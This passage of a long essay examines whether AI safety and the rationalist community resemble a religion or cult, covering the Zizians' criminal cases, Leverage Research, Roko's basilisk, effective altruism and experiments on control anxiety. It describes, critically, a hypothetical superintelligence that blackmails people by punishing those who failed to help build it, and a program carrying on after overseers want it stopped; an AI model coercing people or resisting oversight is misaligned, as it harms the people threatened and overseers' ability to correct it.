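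Thiel's lectures also pose a problem for Gebru and Torres's argument. Globaia lists him among the rationalist community's major funders, yet he now suggests that the community's founder resembles the Antichrist. Evidently, people can share a funder, a vocabulary and an interest in the end of the world and still disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy.

### "The cult of AI"

Critics still applied the comparison to AI's builders in 2026. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) writes of a "cult of AI" among billionaires. Maréchal's main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June partly on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close. Drawing on TESCREAL, Maréchal says believers expect to upload their minds, expect posthumans to succeed our species, and want a world in which most people are superfluous. Maréchal once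 thought such ideas too strange to debate, but decided otherwise in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power".

Maréchal has good reasons to worry about Musk's power, whether or not Musk belongs to a cult. Barker would ask who the members are, what the leaders demand of them and what happens to those who leave, but Maréchal's complaints are mostly about wealth and politics. Maréchal also says these beliefs are the source of the widespread view that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. Some people may have picked up the view that way, but others may base it on what AI can already do, which doesn't require believing in uploading.

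The people in the table below have all used religious language about AI or about one another.

| Person or group | Attitude to advanced AI | Religious language | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | Welcomes it | "Godhead" | AI |
| Kurzweil | Welcomes it | Agrees that it is his religion | Himself |
| Effective accelerationists | Welcome it | "Meta-religion" | Themselves |
| Andreessen | Welcomes it | "Cult" | People who fear AI |
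| Thiel | Fears those who would stop it | "Antichrist" | People who would restrain technology |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Builds it | "Creating God or something" | Others in the industry |
| Hinton | Fears losing control | "Godlike" | AI |
| Tegmark | Fears losing control | "Modern-day prophets" | Heads of AI companies |
| Maréchal | Distrusts the promises and the builders | "Cult" | Billionaires who build AI |

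Both the worried and the hopeful use religious language. The table cannot show which side uses it more, because journalists seek out such remarks and print the best ones. Those in the table who accept the word "religion" for their own beliefs are all optimists, while Hinton and Tegmark use religious terms for the machine or the people making it. With so few examples, this difference may be chance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if fear of AI were more religious than optimism about it.

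The comparison to religion fits both sides about equally well, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Bristow and colleagues find that the underlying disagreement between safety and ethics researchers is about how likely an AI is to escape human control. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about the same question, and neither man's metaphors are evidence about the answer.

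## Cult-like groups in the rationalist community

In the everyday sense, a cult is a group whose leaders control how members live, isolate them from outsiders and punish disagreement, and where nobody can challenge the person at the top. Using religious language is not enough to make a group a cult in this sense. Defining a cult by its conduct answers Barker's objection that the word assumes its own conclusion, because other people can check each part of the accusation and may find it false.

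Critics have described groups of very different sizes as cult-like, and the evidence gets weaker as the groups get larger. Reporters say it of a handful of people linked to six deaths, and Torres says it of effective altruism, a movement of thousands. Gyges (2026) goes furthest in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, describing everyone in AI safety outside a core group around Yudkowsky as in effect a "smokescreen" for it.

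People count a group's cult-like traits without asking which ones do harm. In a 2021 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, its host, Spencer Greenberg, guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. He thought the rationalist community obviously had one of these traits: strong beliefs that most of society doesn't share. Vegans have such beliefs too, but we can't tell from that how they treat one another.

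### The Zizians

"Zizians" is the name outsiders use for a loose group around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes them as vegan anarchist transhumanists. LaSota had been part of the rationalist scene around San Francisco but fell out with it. In November 2019 LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrances to a retreat centre to protest against the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a rationalist organisation holding an event there. Police arrested all four. In August 2022 someone reported that LaSota had fallen off a boat near San Francisco. She was alive, and Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reports a suspicion that she faked her death. Most rationalists are appalled by the group, according to the newsletter The Ruffian.

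The six deaths happened in four incidents. The table separates what happened from what the authorities allege.

| Incident | Who died | Allegation | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | A member of the group | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind | Two members were awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania, later in 2022 | The parents of Michelle Zajko, a member | The authorities call Zajko a person of interest | A person of interest is not a defendant |
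| California, January 2025 | Lind, the main witness to the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder murdered him | Snyder was awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Vermont, three days later | David Maland, a US border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut opened fire on agents who had stopped her and Bauckholt on a motorway | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty |

Ramer (2026) describes the Vermont shooting in *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*. Agents had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt for several days, after a hotel employee reported seeing them with guns and black tactical gear. An agent returned fire, killing Bauckholt and wounding Youngblut. Federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, although Vermont abolished its own in 1972 (Ramer and Richer, 2025, *Prosecutors seek death penalty against Zizians member*). In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer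 complained that the government had shared only limited evidence after 18 months, and he feared that recordings on officers' private phones might disappear. The court had not yet set a hearing, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026).

The Maryland cases are about lesser offences. In February 2025 a landowner in Frostburg found LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, living in box trucks on his property. Prosecutors charged them with trespassing, hindering a police officer, and gun and LSD offences. The court postponed their trial until June 2026 after Zajko dismissed her lawyer (Associated Press, 2026). Zajko is also charged with lying on her application to buy the gun that killed Maland, and LaSota with being an armed fugitive, according to the Independent. Early in 2026 seven members were in jail in three states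 awaiting trial (WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*). Blank was released on bail on 20 February (Associated Press, *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out*, 2026). In November LaSota was preparing to represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

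It is uncertain how much LaSota controlled anyone. A prosecutor told a Maryland court that she "appears to be the leader of an extremist group", but the Maryland charges against her don't concern any of the deaths. Snyder seems to have known her mainly through her blog. His closest known tie was to Youngblut, with whom he had applied for a marriage licence. At a hearing in January 2026, the three Maryland defendants asked to prepare their defence together, and LaSota said that she would "repudiate any notion of protecting me from our codefendants". Zajko and Blank agreed at once, CBS News reported. They may have been obeying her, or they may have agreed as friends facing the same charges naturally would.

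The evidence of isolation is better. Several people Brennan interviewed said the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for months. Brennan knew of no former members who could describe life inside the group, and calls any account of its inner workings speculative. A trial may produce sworn testimony about them. For now, members of the group are accused of terrible crimes, and the claim that LaSota directed them is unproven.

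### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a workplace, and the complaints about it concern psychological harm rather than violence. Its staff wanted a complete theory of the mind. They drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan points out that someone who was briefly irritated with their partner might report that they did not love them, and end the relationship.

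When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and the occult. They came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. The word was a metaphor at first, but many came to take it literally. Eventually, they had to consider colleagues' beliefs about magic even when deciding who should pick up the groceries, and rival factions fought each other with rituals.

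Researchers lived, socialised and dated within the organisation. It provided their meals and transport, handled their post and looked after them when its own psychological sessions drove them into crisis. Some of this was probably kindness, and sharing a house saved money. But people lost touch with everyone outside it, and some were helpless when they left. Research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not restrain the rest.

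Leverage differs from the popular picture of a cult in that nobody Brennan spoke to put all the blame on one person. In the worst groups, everyone was both victim and perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks caused by a session she had undergone. Other groups stayed fairly normal, including one that developed a cryptocurrency.

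People disagree about how far Leverage's influence spread. *EA 1.0 vs EA 2.0*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Leverage organised the movement's first summit in 2013 and gained full control of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018. A reader replied that Leverage had never taken over effective altruism as a whole. Both could be right, because most effective altruists never worked at the Centre. Even a brief takeover of such a central charity would still be a serious failure of governance.

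### Brennan's explanation

Brennan interviewed ten people for the 2025 essay. Some had belonged to Leverage, some had known the Zizians, and some came from Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill. Others remembered the early rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. *The structure of ideological abuse*, on Brennan's blog, also discloses freelance work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These ties probably made people franker than they would have been with a reporter. They also gave Brennan reasons to think well of the wider community, though the essay is quite critical of it.

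Brennan traces part of the problem to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts, which brought the community together. Readers found in them an implicit promise that people who learned to think properly could solve their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. The promise appealed most to people with serious problems. Many who ended up in the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay rent, and a disproportionate number were transgender people, whose families had often rejected them. People in these situations had less power to object and nowhere else to go.

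Vulnerability alone doesn't explain what happened, though. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He would get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, found a job and recovered, and he now donates to AI safety and global health charities. His beliefs about the stakes were as extreme as anyone's, but Brennan thinks the difference was that his housemates used them to help him acquire real skills.

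Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as secondary, as excuses for sleep deprivation, threats and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs came first. The Zizians had argued for years for an unusual decision theory (a theory of how a rational agent should choose) under which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan says they attacked Lind and fired on police because of this theory, but no court has yet determined who did what, or why. Snyder is stronger evidence that beliefs can come first. If he did kill Lind, nobody was depriving him of sleep or holding him in a house, so ideas he had read would have to explain much of why he did it.

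Beliefs about AI mattered mainly because they raised the stakes. Many rationalists think that AI will cause human extinction unless people make heroic efforts, but most of them lack the skills for a job in the field. Some attach themselves to any project that seems to help, and a manipulative leader can offer one. They may also spend many hours trying to repair their own minds, since people who believe that procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction will try almost anything to cure it. One interviewee who knew the Zizians said that believing the stakes are this high makes small things seem so big that a gunfight with police feels no more serious than an argument about the washing-up. Anna Salamon, who helped to found CFAR, has said that believing AI will bring either utopia or death is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

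But thousands of people hold these beliefs without joining such a group, and some of the harm had little to do with AI. Dill taught his followers in Black Lotus that everyone outside the group acted from hidden selfish motives. One follower considered this the worst thing he did, worse than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs. Dill also had a way of handling objections that didn't depend on beliefs about AI. When a follower objected to his conduct, he would consult several others, and if three said he was wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector.

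Brennan's most useful comparison is of how the groups spent their days. People from healthy groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling thirty eggs in a wok. People from harmful groups remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last crisp signalled selfishness. Groups with an outside task found out when they were wrong, but a group analysing its members' psychology could form beliefs that were far from reality. CFAR also worked on people's minds, but it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that did not help.

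Ten interviews cannot separate these causes, because the same groups tended to have several at once. The interviews do suggest that belief in AI catastrophe is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to go wrong, and that it is more dangerous among isolated people with no practical work to do. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to adopt "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold however good the argument for breaking them seems.

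### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of a frightening idea among rationalists is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. It depends on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had developed. According to this theory, two agents who can predict each other's reasoning may be able to co-operate without ever communicating. Roko extended the idea to agents who live at different times:

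1. Suppose that people will one day build a superintelligence that wants the best for humanity. The sooner it exists, the more suffering it can prevent.
2. It cannot change the past. But people alive today can think about what it will do, and their expectations may affect how hard they work to create it.
3. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew about it and failed to help, they have a reason to help.
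4. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing them, and would have to mean it, because people who foresaw a bluff would ignore it. If they have already died, it could punish simulated copies of them.
5. The threat cannot influence anyone who has never heard of it, so only people who know the argument are at risk.

The last step gave the idea its name, since a basilisk is a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

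The argument resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a sensible person should try to believe in God because belief costs little and the possible loss is infinite. Suppose that helping the AI costs you *c*, that the punishment is a loss of *L*, and that the probability of such an AI is *p*. Helping then seems worthwhile whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If the chance is one in a million but the punishment is a billion times worse than the cost, helping looks like a bargain by a factor of a thousand. The usual objection to Pascal is that there might be another god who punishes exactly the people who took the bet. Likewise, if *q* is the probability of an AI that punishes people for helping, the condition becomes

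(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*,

and nobody has any idea whether *p* is larger than *q*. This isn't only a philosopher's point. LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to expect hostile AIs to have her "tortured until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world, which is nearly the opposite of what Roko's AI would punish.

Unlike Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on what anyone bets, the basilisk can exist only if people build it. If everyone ignores the threat, nobody has a reason to build a machine that carries it out. Yudkowsky also objected that once the AI existed, punishing people could no longer speed up its creation, so a friendly AI would have no reason to do it. He also argued that blackmail across time would require people to know far more about the future machine than they possibly could.

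Yudkowsky rejected the argument and called Roko an idiot, but he also deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. Roko had mentioned somebody having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky also worried that some variant of it might work. The ban was a mistake even by his own standards, because it made the basilisk famous. The episode is mixed evidence of a cult. It looks bad that the founder of a forum devoted to open argument banned an argument. But he did so to suppress an idea he thought false and harmful, rather than to shield a doctrine from criticism, and people who wanted to discuss it went to other websites.

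Singler, the anthropologist, has analysed the basilisk as "implicit religion", meaning a commitment outside any church that takes a religious form. That describes the idea well, but 72% of the roughly 1,500 people who answered a question about Roko's argument in LessWrong's 2016 community survey rejected it. Another 5% thought it was correct, and 23% thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Asked whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, 9% said yes, 12% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79% said no.

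These figures come from volunteers who answered six years after the post, and the survey would have missed anyone the idea had frightened away. Still, they don't support the common picture of a community terrified of being punished by a future AI. Well over a hundred people had been anxious about the idea, though, so Yudkowsky's concern for vulnerable readers had some basis.

### Torres's case against effective altruism

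In December 2025, Torres published a long article arguing that effective altruism is a dangerous cult. Torres repeated the claim in September 2026, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), because the IPO was expected to bring the movement billions of dollars.

The most serious charge is that effective altruists let good ends justify bad means. The sociologist Janja Lalich and the psychologist Michael Langone include the belief that exalted ends justify almost any means in their widely used checklist for cultic groups. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, persuaded the young Sam Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds. MacAskill had argued that this could justify working for what he called "immoral organizations". Bankman-Fried went into cryptocurrency and is now serving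 25 years in prison for fraud. The charge has some force, and Brennan's interviewees also thought that judging acts purely by their consequences was among the riskier ideas to take seriously. But advising someone to work on Wall Street and give the money away is very different from advising them to steal it, and MacAskill publicly condemned the fraud within days of its exposure.

Torres also accuses the leaders of deceiving people about how they lived. They promoted the story of Bankman-Fried's modest habits while he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets. MacAskill talked on television about giving away half his income but didn't mention a budget of up to $10 million for promoting his book, which Torres attributes to a whistleblower. If these details are right, they justify Torres's comparison with television preachers who live in mansions. They are evidence of hypocrisy, which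 is common in charities, churches and governments, but they don't show that anyone controlled the members.

As evidence of secrecy, Torres points to the movement's purchase of a country house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, which most members learned of only because Torres tweeted about it. Members then demanded an explanation on the movement's own forum. Another post there, which Torres also links, urged a rationalist summer programme to return a Czech chateau bought with Bankman-Fried's money. This open criticism counts against calling the movement a cult, since cult members usually can't challenge their leaders in public.

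Other evidence on dissent is also fairly favourable. Torres recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil", and within months Torres more or less agreed. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest with a prize fund of $100,000 for the best criticism of their movement. But a rich movement can easily afford such prizes, and its leaders can praise criticism without acting on it. A worse sign came in 2021, when Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp reported that colleagues had urged them not to publish a critical paper, partly because critics might lose funding. They also made that complaint on the forum, where many readers supported it. So critics can speak, but those who depend on a few large donors may have to consider whether criticism will affect their next grant.

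How hard a group is to leave is a better test of whether it is a cult than how many odd beliefs its members hold. *A hypothesis for why some people mistake EA for a cult*, a post on the same forum, argues that a cult deliberately makes leaving difficult, for instance by moving people away from home and cutting off their other relationships, so that it can demand more of them. Effective altruism does none of this to a teacher in Leeds who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, and she can stop by cancelling her direct debit. Someone who works for an effective altruist charity, lives with colleagues and is dating one of them would lose much more by leaving, even if nobody had planned it that way.

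The word "cult" doesn't fit the whole movement on the points that matter most to its members. They can disagree openly, no leader commands them, and most can leave whenever they like. Torres's complaints about money, honesty and influence don't depend on the movement being a cult, and would be easier to investigate without that label.

### What a few groups show about thousands of people

Yudkowsky expected some of this trouble. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), he argued that even a good cause with no hidden flaw can turn cultish, because people favour their own group and enjoy agreeing with one another. A movement that does nothing to resist these tendencies will grow more cultish over time. He thought it more sensible to ask how cultish a group had become, and where, than whether it was a cult. The essay is part of the Sequences, the founding posts that several of Brennan's interviewees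 described as raw material for a cult, so its warning was evidently not enough to prevent cult-like groups from forming. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult, keeps away from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

Effective altruists have proposed safeguards of their own. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* recommends less jargon, speakers of different ages and backgrounds, and breakfast seminars for people with families. These measures would make the movement less insular, but they would do little for someone whose landlord, employer and therapist are the same organisation, as was the case at Leverage.

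Critics often treat the small groups as evidence of what the wider community is like. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the history of abusive experiments among rationalists matters now that the community's alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI. He also describes the Secular Solstice, a yearly ceremony that Raymond Arnold started in a New York apartment in 2011. Nearly 500 people attended in December 2025, in a Berkeley music hall. A choir of 28 sang, the chandeliers went out one by one, and at the darkest point Arnold told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold helps run LessWrong and has described his role in the community as that of a "village priest".

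The concert about death is evidence for the descriptive claim. Ritual was one of the features of religion that AI safety seemed to lack, and the rationalist wing has a moving one, though nobody at it worships anything. The concert is not evidence of a cult, because nothing in Duncan's description suggests that anyone made people attend or would have punished them for staying away.

Judging whether rationalists produce more than their share of harmful groups requires a base rate, and the obvious ones mislead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the community has averaged 10,000 people over 15 years, or 150,000 person-years. In the United States about five people in 100,000 die by homicide each year. If rationalists killed at the national rate, they would have been responsible for about

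150,000 × 5/100,000 = 7.5 deaths.

Of the six deaths linked to the Zizians, four (Lind, Maland and Zajko's parents) are killings that members might have committed. That total is unremarkable by this standard, but the standard is too lenient because well-educated people commit far fewer murders than average. With 3,000 people instead of 10,000, the expected number would fall to about two. Since all four deaths involve one small circle, they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones. Any calculation of this kind is weak evidence about the community.

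Counting groups would be better than counting deaths. Brennan estimates that the rationalist community has had perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no apparent harm. A fair comparison would include other communities that draw idealistic young people into shared houses and demanding projects, such as meditation movements, campus ministries, radical political groups and start-ups. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as harm, include the group houses where nothing went wrong, and look equally hard everywhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than one without. Nobody seems to have made the comparison, so that view and its opposite both remain guesses.

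Membership is also hard to define. Snyder counts as a Zizian largely because he read a blog and knew Youngblut. Gyges avoids this problem by treating AI safety researchers with no link to the Berkeley core as cover for it, but then no researcher's conduct could count against the theory. A fair count has to include the engineer who tests models at a university and goes home to her family, and she is evidence that the field is not a cult.

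## Experiments on loss of control and belief

Most people who fear losing control of AI have never belonged to a group like Leverage, so the pressures inside such groups can't explain their fear. Control anxiety might, because anyone can feel that they are losing control of events. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether that feeling changes what people believe, and their results provide a fairly direct test of this explanation.

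### An old fear

The fear that machines might escape their makers' control is older than AI research. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called it the "Frankenstein complex", which makes it sound like a symptom. In his robot stories it is usually a prejudice of people who don't understand how carefully engineers have made the robots safe. The political theorist Langdon Winner took the fear more seriously and thought it revealed something true about how societies behave. His book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined a long line of writers who believed that technology had escaped human control. Winner put much of the blame on people, who adjust their aims to suit the machines they have. In his reading of Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein's real failing is that he abandons the creature he has made.

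In *AI anxiety* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio trace the more recent alarm about AI to three mistakes in reasoning. Alarmed people look only at the program and forget the humans around it, confuse the autonomy of a computer program with that of a person, and have a wrong idea of how technology develops. Johnson and Verdicchio think there are good reasons to be anxious about AI, but not the ones alarmists usually give.

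Johnson and Verdicchio's point about forgotten humans is a useful correction, because a company that loses control of a system will first have made a series of decisions that somebody could have made differently. The danger remains, though, since people under commercial pressure may keep making the same decisions. Their point about autonomy works against anyone who imagines a machine longing for freedom. It is weaker against the worry that a program will carry on with a task after its overseers want it to stop, because a program could do that without anything like a human will. With both points, they dispute the reasons people give for their belief. According to the control-anxiety account, those reasons hardly matter, because distress would have produced the belief without them.

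### Compensatory control theory

Aaron Kay and other social psychologists have proposed a theory of how such distress could work, called compensatory control theory. It has four steps.

1. People want to feel that they control what happens to them.
2. When something weakens that feeling, such as an illness or the loss of a job, they find this unpleasant and try to get the feeling back.
3. If they can't do so by acting, they can do it by believing. A belief helps if it makes the world seem orderly instead of random.
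4. One source of order can replace another. Someone who loses confidence in the government may come to overestimate their own influence.

Landau, Kay and Whitson reviewed the research in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (2015) and described four ways in which people restore the feeling:

- They build up their sense of their own power.
- They attach themselves to an outside power that seems to act on their behalf, such as God or the state.
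- They look for clear links between actions and results in the situation that upset them.
- They come to prefer simple, clear and consistent accounts of the world in general, even about matters that have nothing to do with what upset them, and even if the account is bad news.

Anthropologists and psychologists had noticed patterns like these long before anyone ran the experiments. Baseball pitchers, whose results depend heavily on luck, are especially likely to believe that a particular shirt helps them win. But pitchers may differ from other players in other ways too, so researchers needed to take control away from randomly chosen people and see whether their beliefs changed.

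### The original experiments

*Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments of this kind, which tested whether people who lack control see patterns that are not there. The table gives a main result from each experiment, and two from the one with 25 people. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if control had no effect, and psychologists usually count a result as a finding if P is below 0.05.

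| How people lost control | People | What the researchers measured | Lacking control | Comparison | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback on a puzzle | 29 | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
| Random feedback on a puzzle | 36 | Images seen in 12 grainy pictures that contained none | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Recalling an event they could not control | 41 | Belief that a superstitious act had worked | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
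| Recalling a threat they could not control | 25 | Images seen in random dots | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Recalling a threat they could not control | 25 | Belief in a conspiracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| Reading that the stock market was volatile | 44 | Choosing the company with less news | 25% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Recalling an event they could not control | 50 | Images seen in 12 grainy pictures that contained none | 5.4 | 3.2 to 3.5 | 0.03 |

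In the stock market experiment, participants read twice as much good news as bad about each of two companies, but half as much news in total about one as about the other. People who thought the market was volatile remembered an average of five bad reports about the company with less news, when there had been four, and avoided investing in it.

Two of the designs matter for the argument about AI. The 25 people who recalled a threat differed only in how much control they had had, so fear alone could not account for what they saw. In the experiment with 50 people, those who recalled a loss of control and then answered questions about a value they cherished saw no more false images than people who had recalled nothing. If such a mild exercise removes the effect, the effect presumably comes from discomfort, as the theory requires.

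Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but replied that only a large effect could have reached significance in samples of that size, and that the results were consistent. The first argument is weak because chance often exaggerates differences in small samples, and only the exaggerated ones reach significance. Small studies therefore tend to report effects that are too big. The P values are also suspiciously alike, since a strong effect would normally produce some far below 0.03.

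Kay and colleagues applied the theory to religion and politics in *God and the Government* (2008). In their first study, they asked people to recall a pleasant event over which they had had either complete control or none. They chose pleasant events so that a bad mood could not explain the result. People who recalled an uncontrolled event were then more inclined to believe that God, or something like God, controls what happens in the universe. Which kind of event they recalled made no difference to their belief in God as a creator. This suggested that people wanted somebody in charge, and that religion in general did not offer the same comfort.

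In another experiment, people who felt less control defended their political system more strongly. Conversely, people who read a text questioning the usefulness of such systems overestimated their own control. In data from 67 countries, people who felt they had little control over their lives tended to want more government control. This last finding is only a correlation, and it could arise because domineering governments make people feel powerless.

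### What happened when others repeated them

The experiment about God became very influential, although it had only about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that a study that small had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size that later research suggested. With Kay as a co-author, they repeated the experiment with 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. They agreed on the analysis with reviewers before collecting data, so nobody could choose one afterwards for the result it gave.

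The effect did not appear. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrolled event scored 2.55 and the others 2.76, a difference in the wrong direction. The Americans scored 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch data were 5.4 times as likely if there was no effect, and the American data 11.2 times as likely. These are ratios of the kind that appears in Bayes' rule. A reader who began by thinking the effect as likely as not should, after seeing the American results alone, give it a probability of

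1 / (1 + 11.2) ≈ 8%.

This is weakened as a test of the theory because participants felt no less in control of their lives after recalling events over which they had little control. That is unsurprising, since the events could be minor. One American wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid the bill at dinner. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore showed that this procedure doesn't change belief in God, but they could not show what a real loss of control would do.

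Americans who felt less in control of their lives did believe somewhat more firmly in a controlling God. There was no such link in the Netherlands, where religion is weaker and the welfare state stronger. The theory can explain the American correlation, but so can logic, because someone who thinks God runs everything must think they control less themselves.

Michiel van Elk, who also worked on that replication, and Lodder tested the wider theory in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). They ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other beings where there are none. Across the seven they found positive evidence that the loss of control had no effect. They also reran the meta-analysis, or pooled statistical analysis, from the 2015 review by Landau, Kay and Whitson. That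 review had combined 55 studies and found a correlation of 0.25 between reduced control and a preference for structure, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Van Elk and Lodder found strong signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. After they allowed for this, the correlation was 0.186, according to Hoogeveen and colleagues. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in people's answers that control would explain:

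0.186² ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%.

Hoogeveen and colleagues still describe an effect of that size as robust. But the estimate depends on a statistical guess about how many failed experiments went unpublished, and their own large experiment found no effect.

The evidence that loss of control increases belief in conspiracies is even weaker. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled published and unpublished studies and found an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero and not statistically significant. The predicted effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about particular conspiracy theories than when they asked about conspiracies in general. Defenders of the control-anxiety account could cite this as limited support, since the fear that AI will escape its makers is also a particular belief.

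Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, offer a reason for the conflicting results. They reread 627 students' memories from earlier experiments and found that memories of having control and memories of lacking it differed in many other ways, including how emotional they were and which part of life they concerned. In a new experiment with 506 people, the versions of the memory task also differed in how they affected people's feelings and general sense of control. An old positive result might therefore be an effect of emotion, and a new negative one might mean that the task didn't make anyone feel powerless. Some participants had said it was impossible to feel completely in control or completely out of control, so the researchers dropped those words from the instructions.

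*Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* (Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche, 2026) reports five more studies, which tested whether people who feel powerless pay closer attention to the rules of their own group. None gave convincing support. The first had little chance of detecting an effect, because it had only 117 participants and most of them remembered the rules almost perfectly. The paper is still a good example of how failures can go unreported for years, since the researchers ran one of the five studies during the 2016 European football championship and published it ten years later.

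Surveys avoid the problem of artificial memories, but they can't establish causes. Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies*, surveyed 12,779 people and found that those who were short of money felt less in control of their lives. According to the theory, strong public institutions should weaken this link by supplying order from outside. Hilbert and colleagues found the opposite, that the link was weaker where institutions and welfare were weaker.

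### What the theory predicts about AI

Even if the theory is right, it explains why people who feel powerless adopt beliefs that make them feel better. Believing that nobody will be able to control AI is unlikely to make them feel better, because it gives them one more thing they can't control. Critics who say that control anxiety produces fear of AI have therefore usually applied the theory backwards.

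The following table sets out what the theory seems to predict for six beliefs about AI.

| Belief | What it offers someone who feels powerless | Should loss of control strengthen it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wise superintelligence will look after humanity | A protector | Yes |
| The government has AI safely in hand | A protector | Yes |
| Technology will go on solving our problems | An orderly future | Yes |
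| AI will certainly kill everyone by a known date | A clear story, but no protection | Possibly |
| People can prevent a disaster if they act now | Something to do | Possibly |
| AI may escape control, and nobody knows how likely this is | Neither order nor protection | No |

Belief in certain catastrophe is harder to explain as a response to loss of control. Landau, Kay and Whitson argue that people who lack control prefer a clear account of the world even when it brings bad news, such as a gloomy forecast about their health. A prediction that everyone will die in 2030 might appeal for the same reason. Greenaway and colleagues, in *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition and Belief in Precognition Increases Control*, add that believing someone can foresee the future may itself restore a feeling of control. If so, detailed AI timelines would be comforting even when they end badly.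 However, van Elk and Lodder also tested belief in precognition and found no effect.

A story with a villain may comfort people too. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* proposes that people who feel powerless should favour conspiracy theories because a world secretly run by schemers is still orderly. Bukowski and colleagues report that this idea was part of an unsuccessful series of experiments. In any case, it would apply better to the theory that AI companies are faking the danger to make money, in which clever people control events, than to the fear that nobody will be in control.

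The theory may therefore explain some alarm, but mainly among people who are certain. It could help to explain Yampolskiy's 99.99%, although there is no evidence that it does. It doesn't explain well why someone who admits to guessing would estimate 10% or 20%, because that person has given up the comfort of knowing how things will turn out. The theory might also explain why some people enjoy campaigning, which gives them a part to play, but something else would have to make them worried first.

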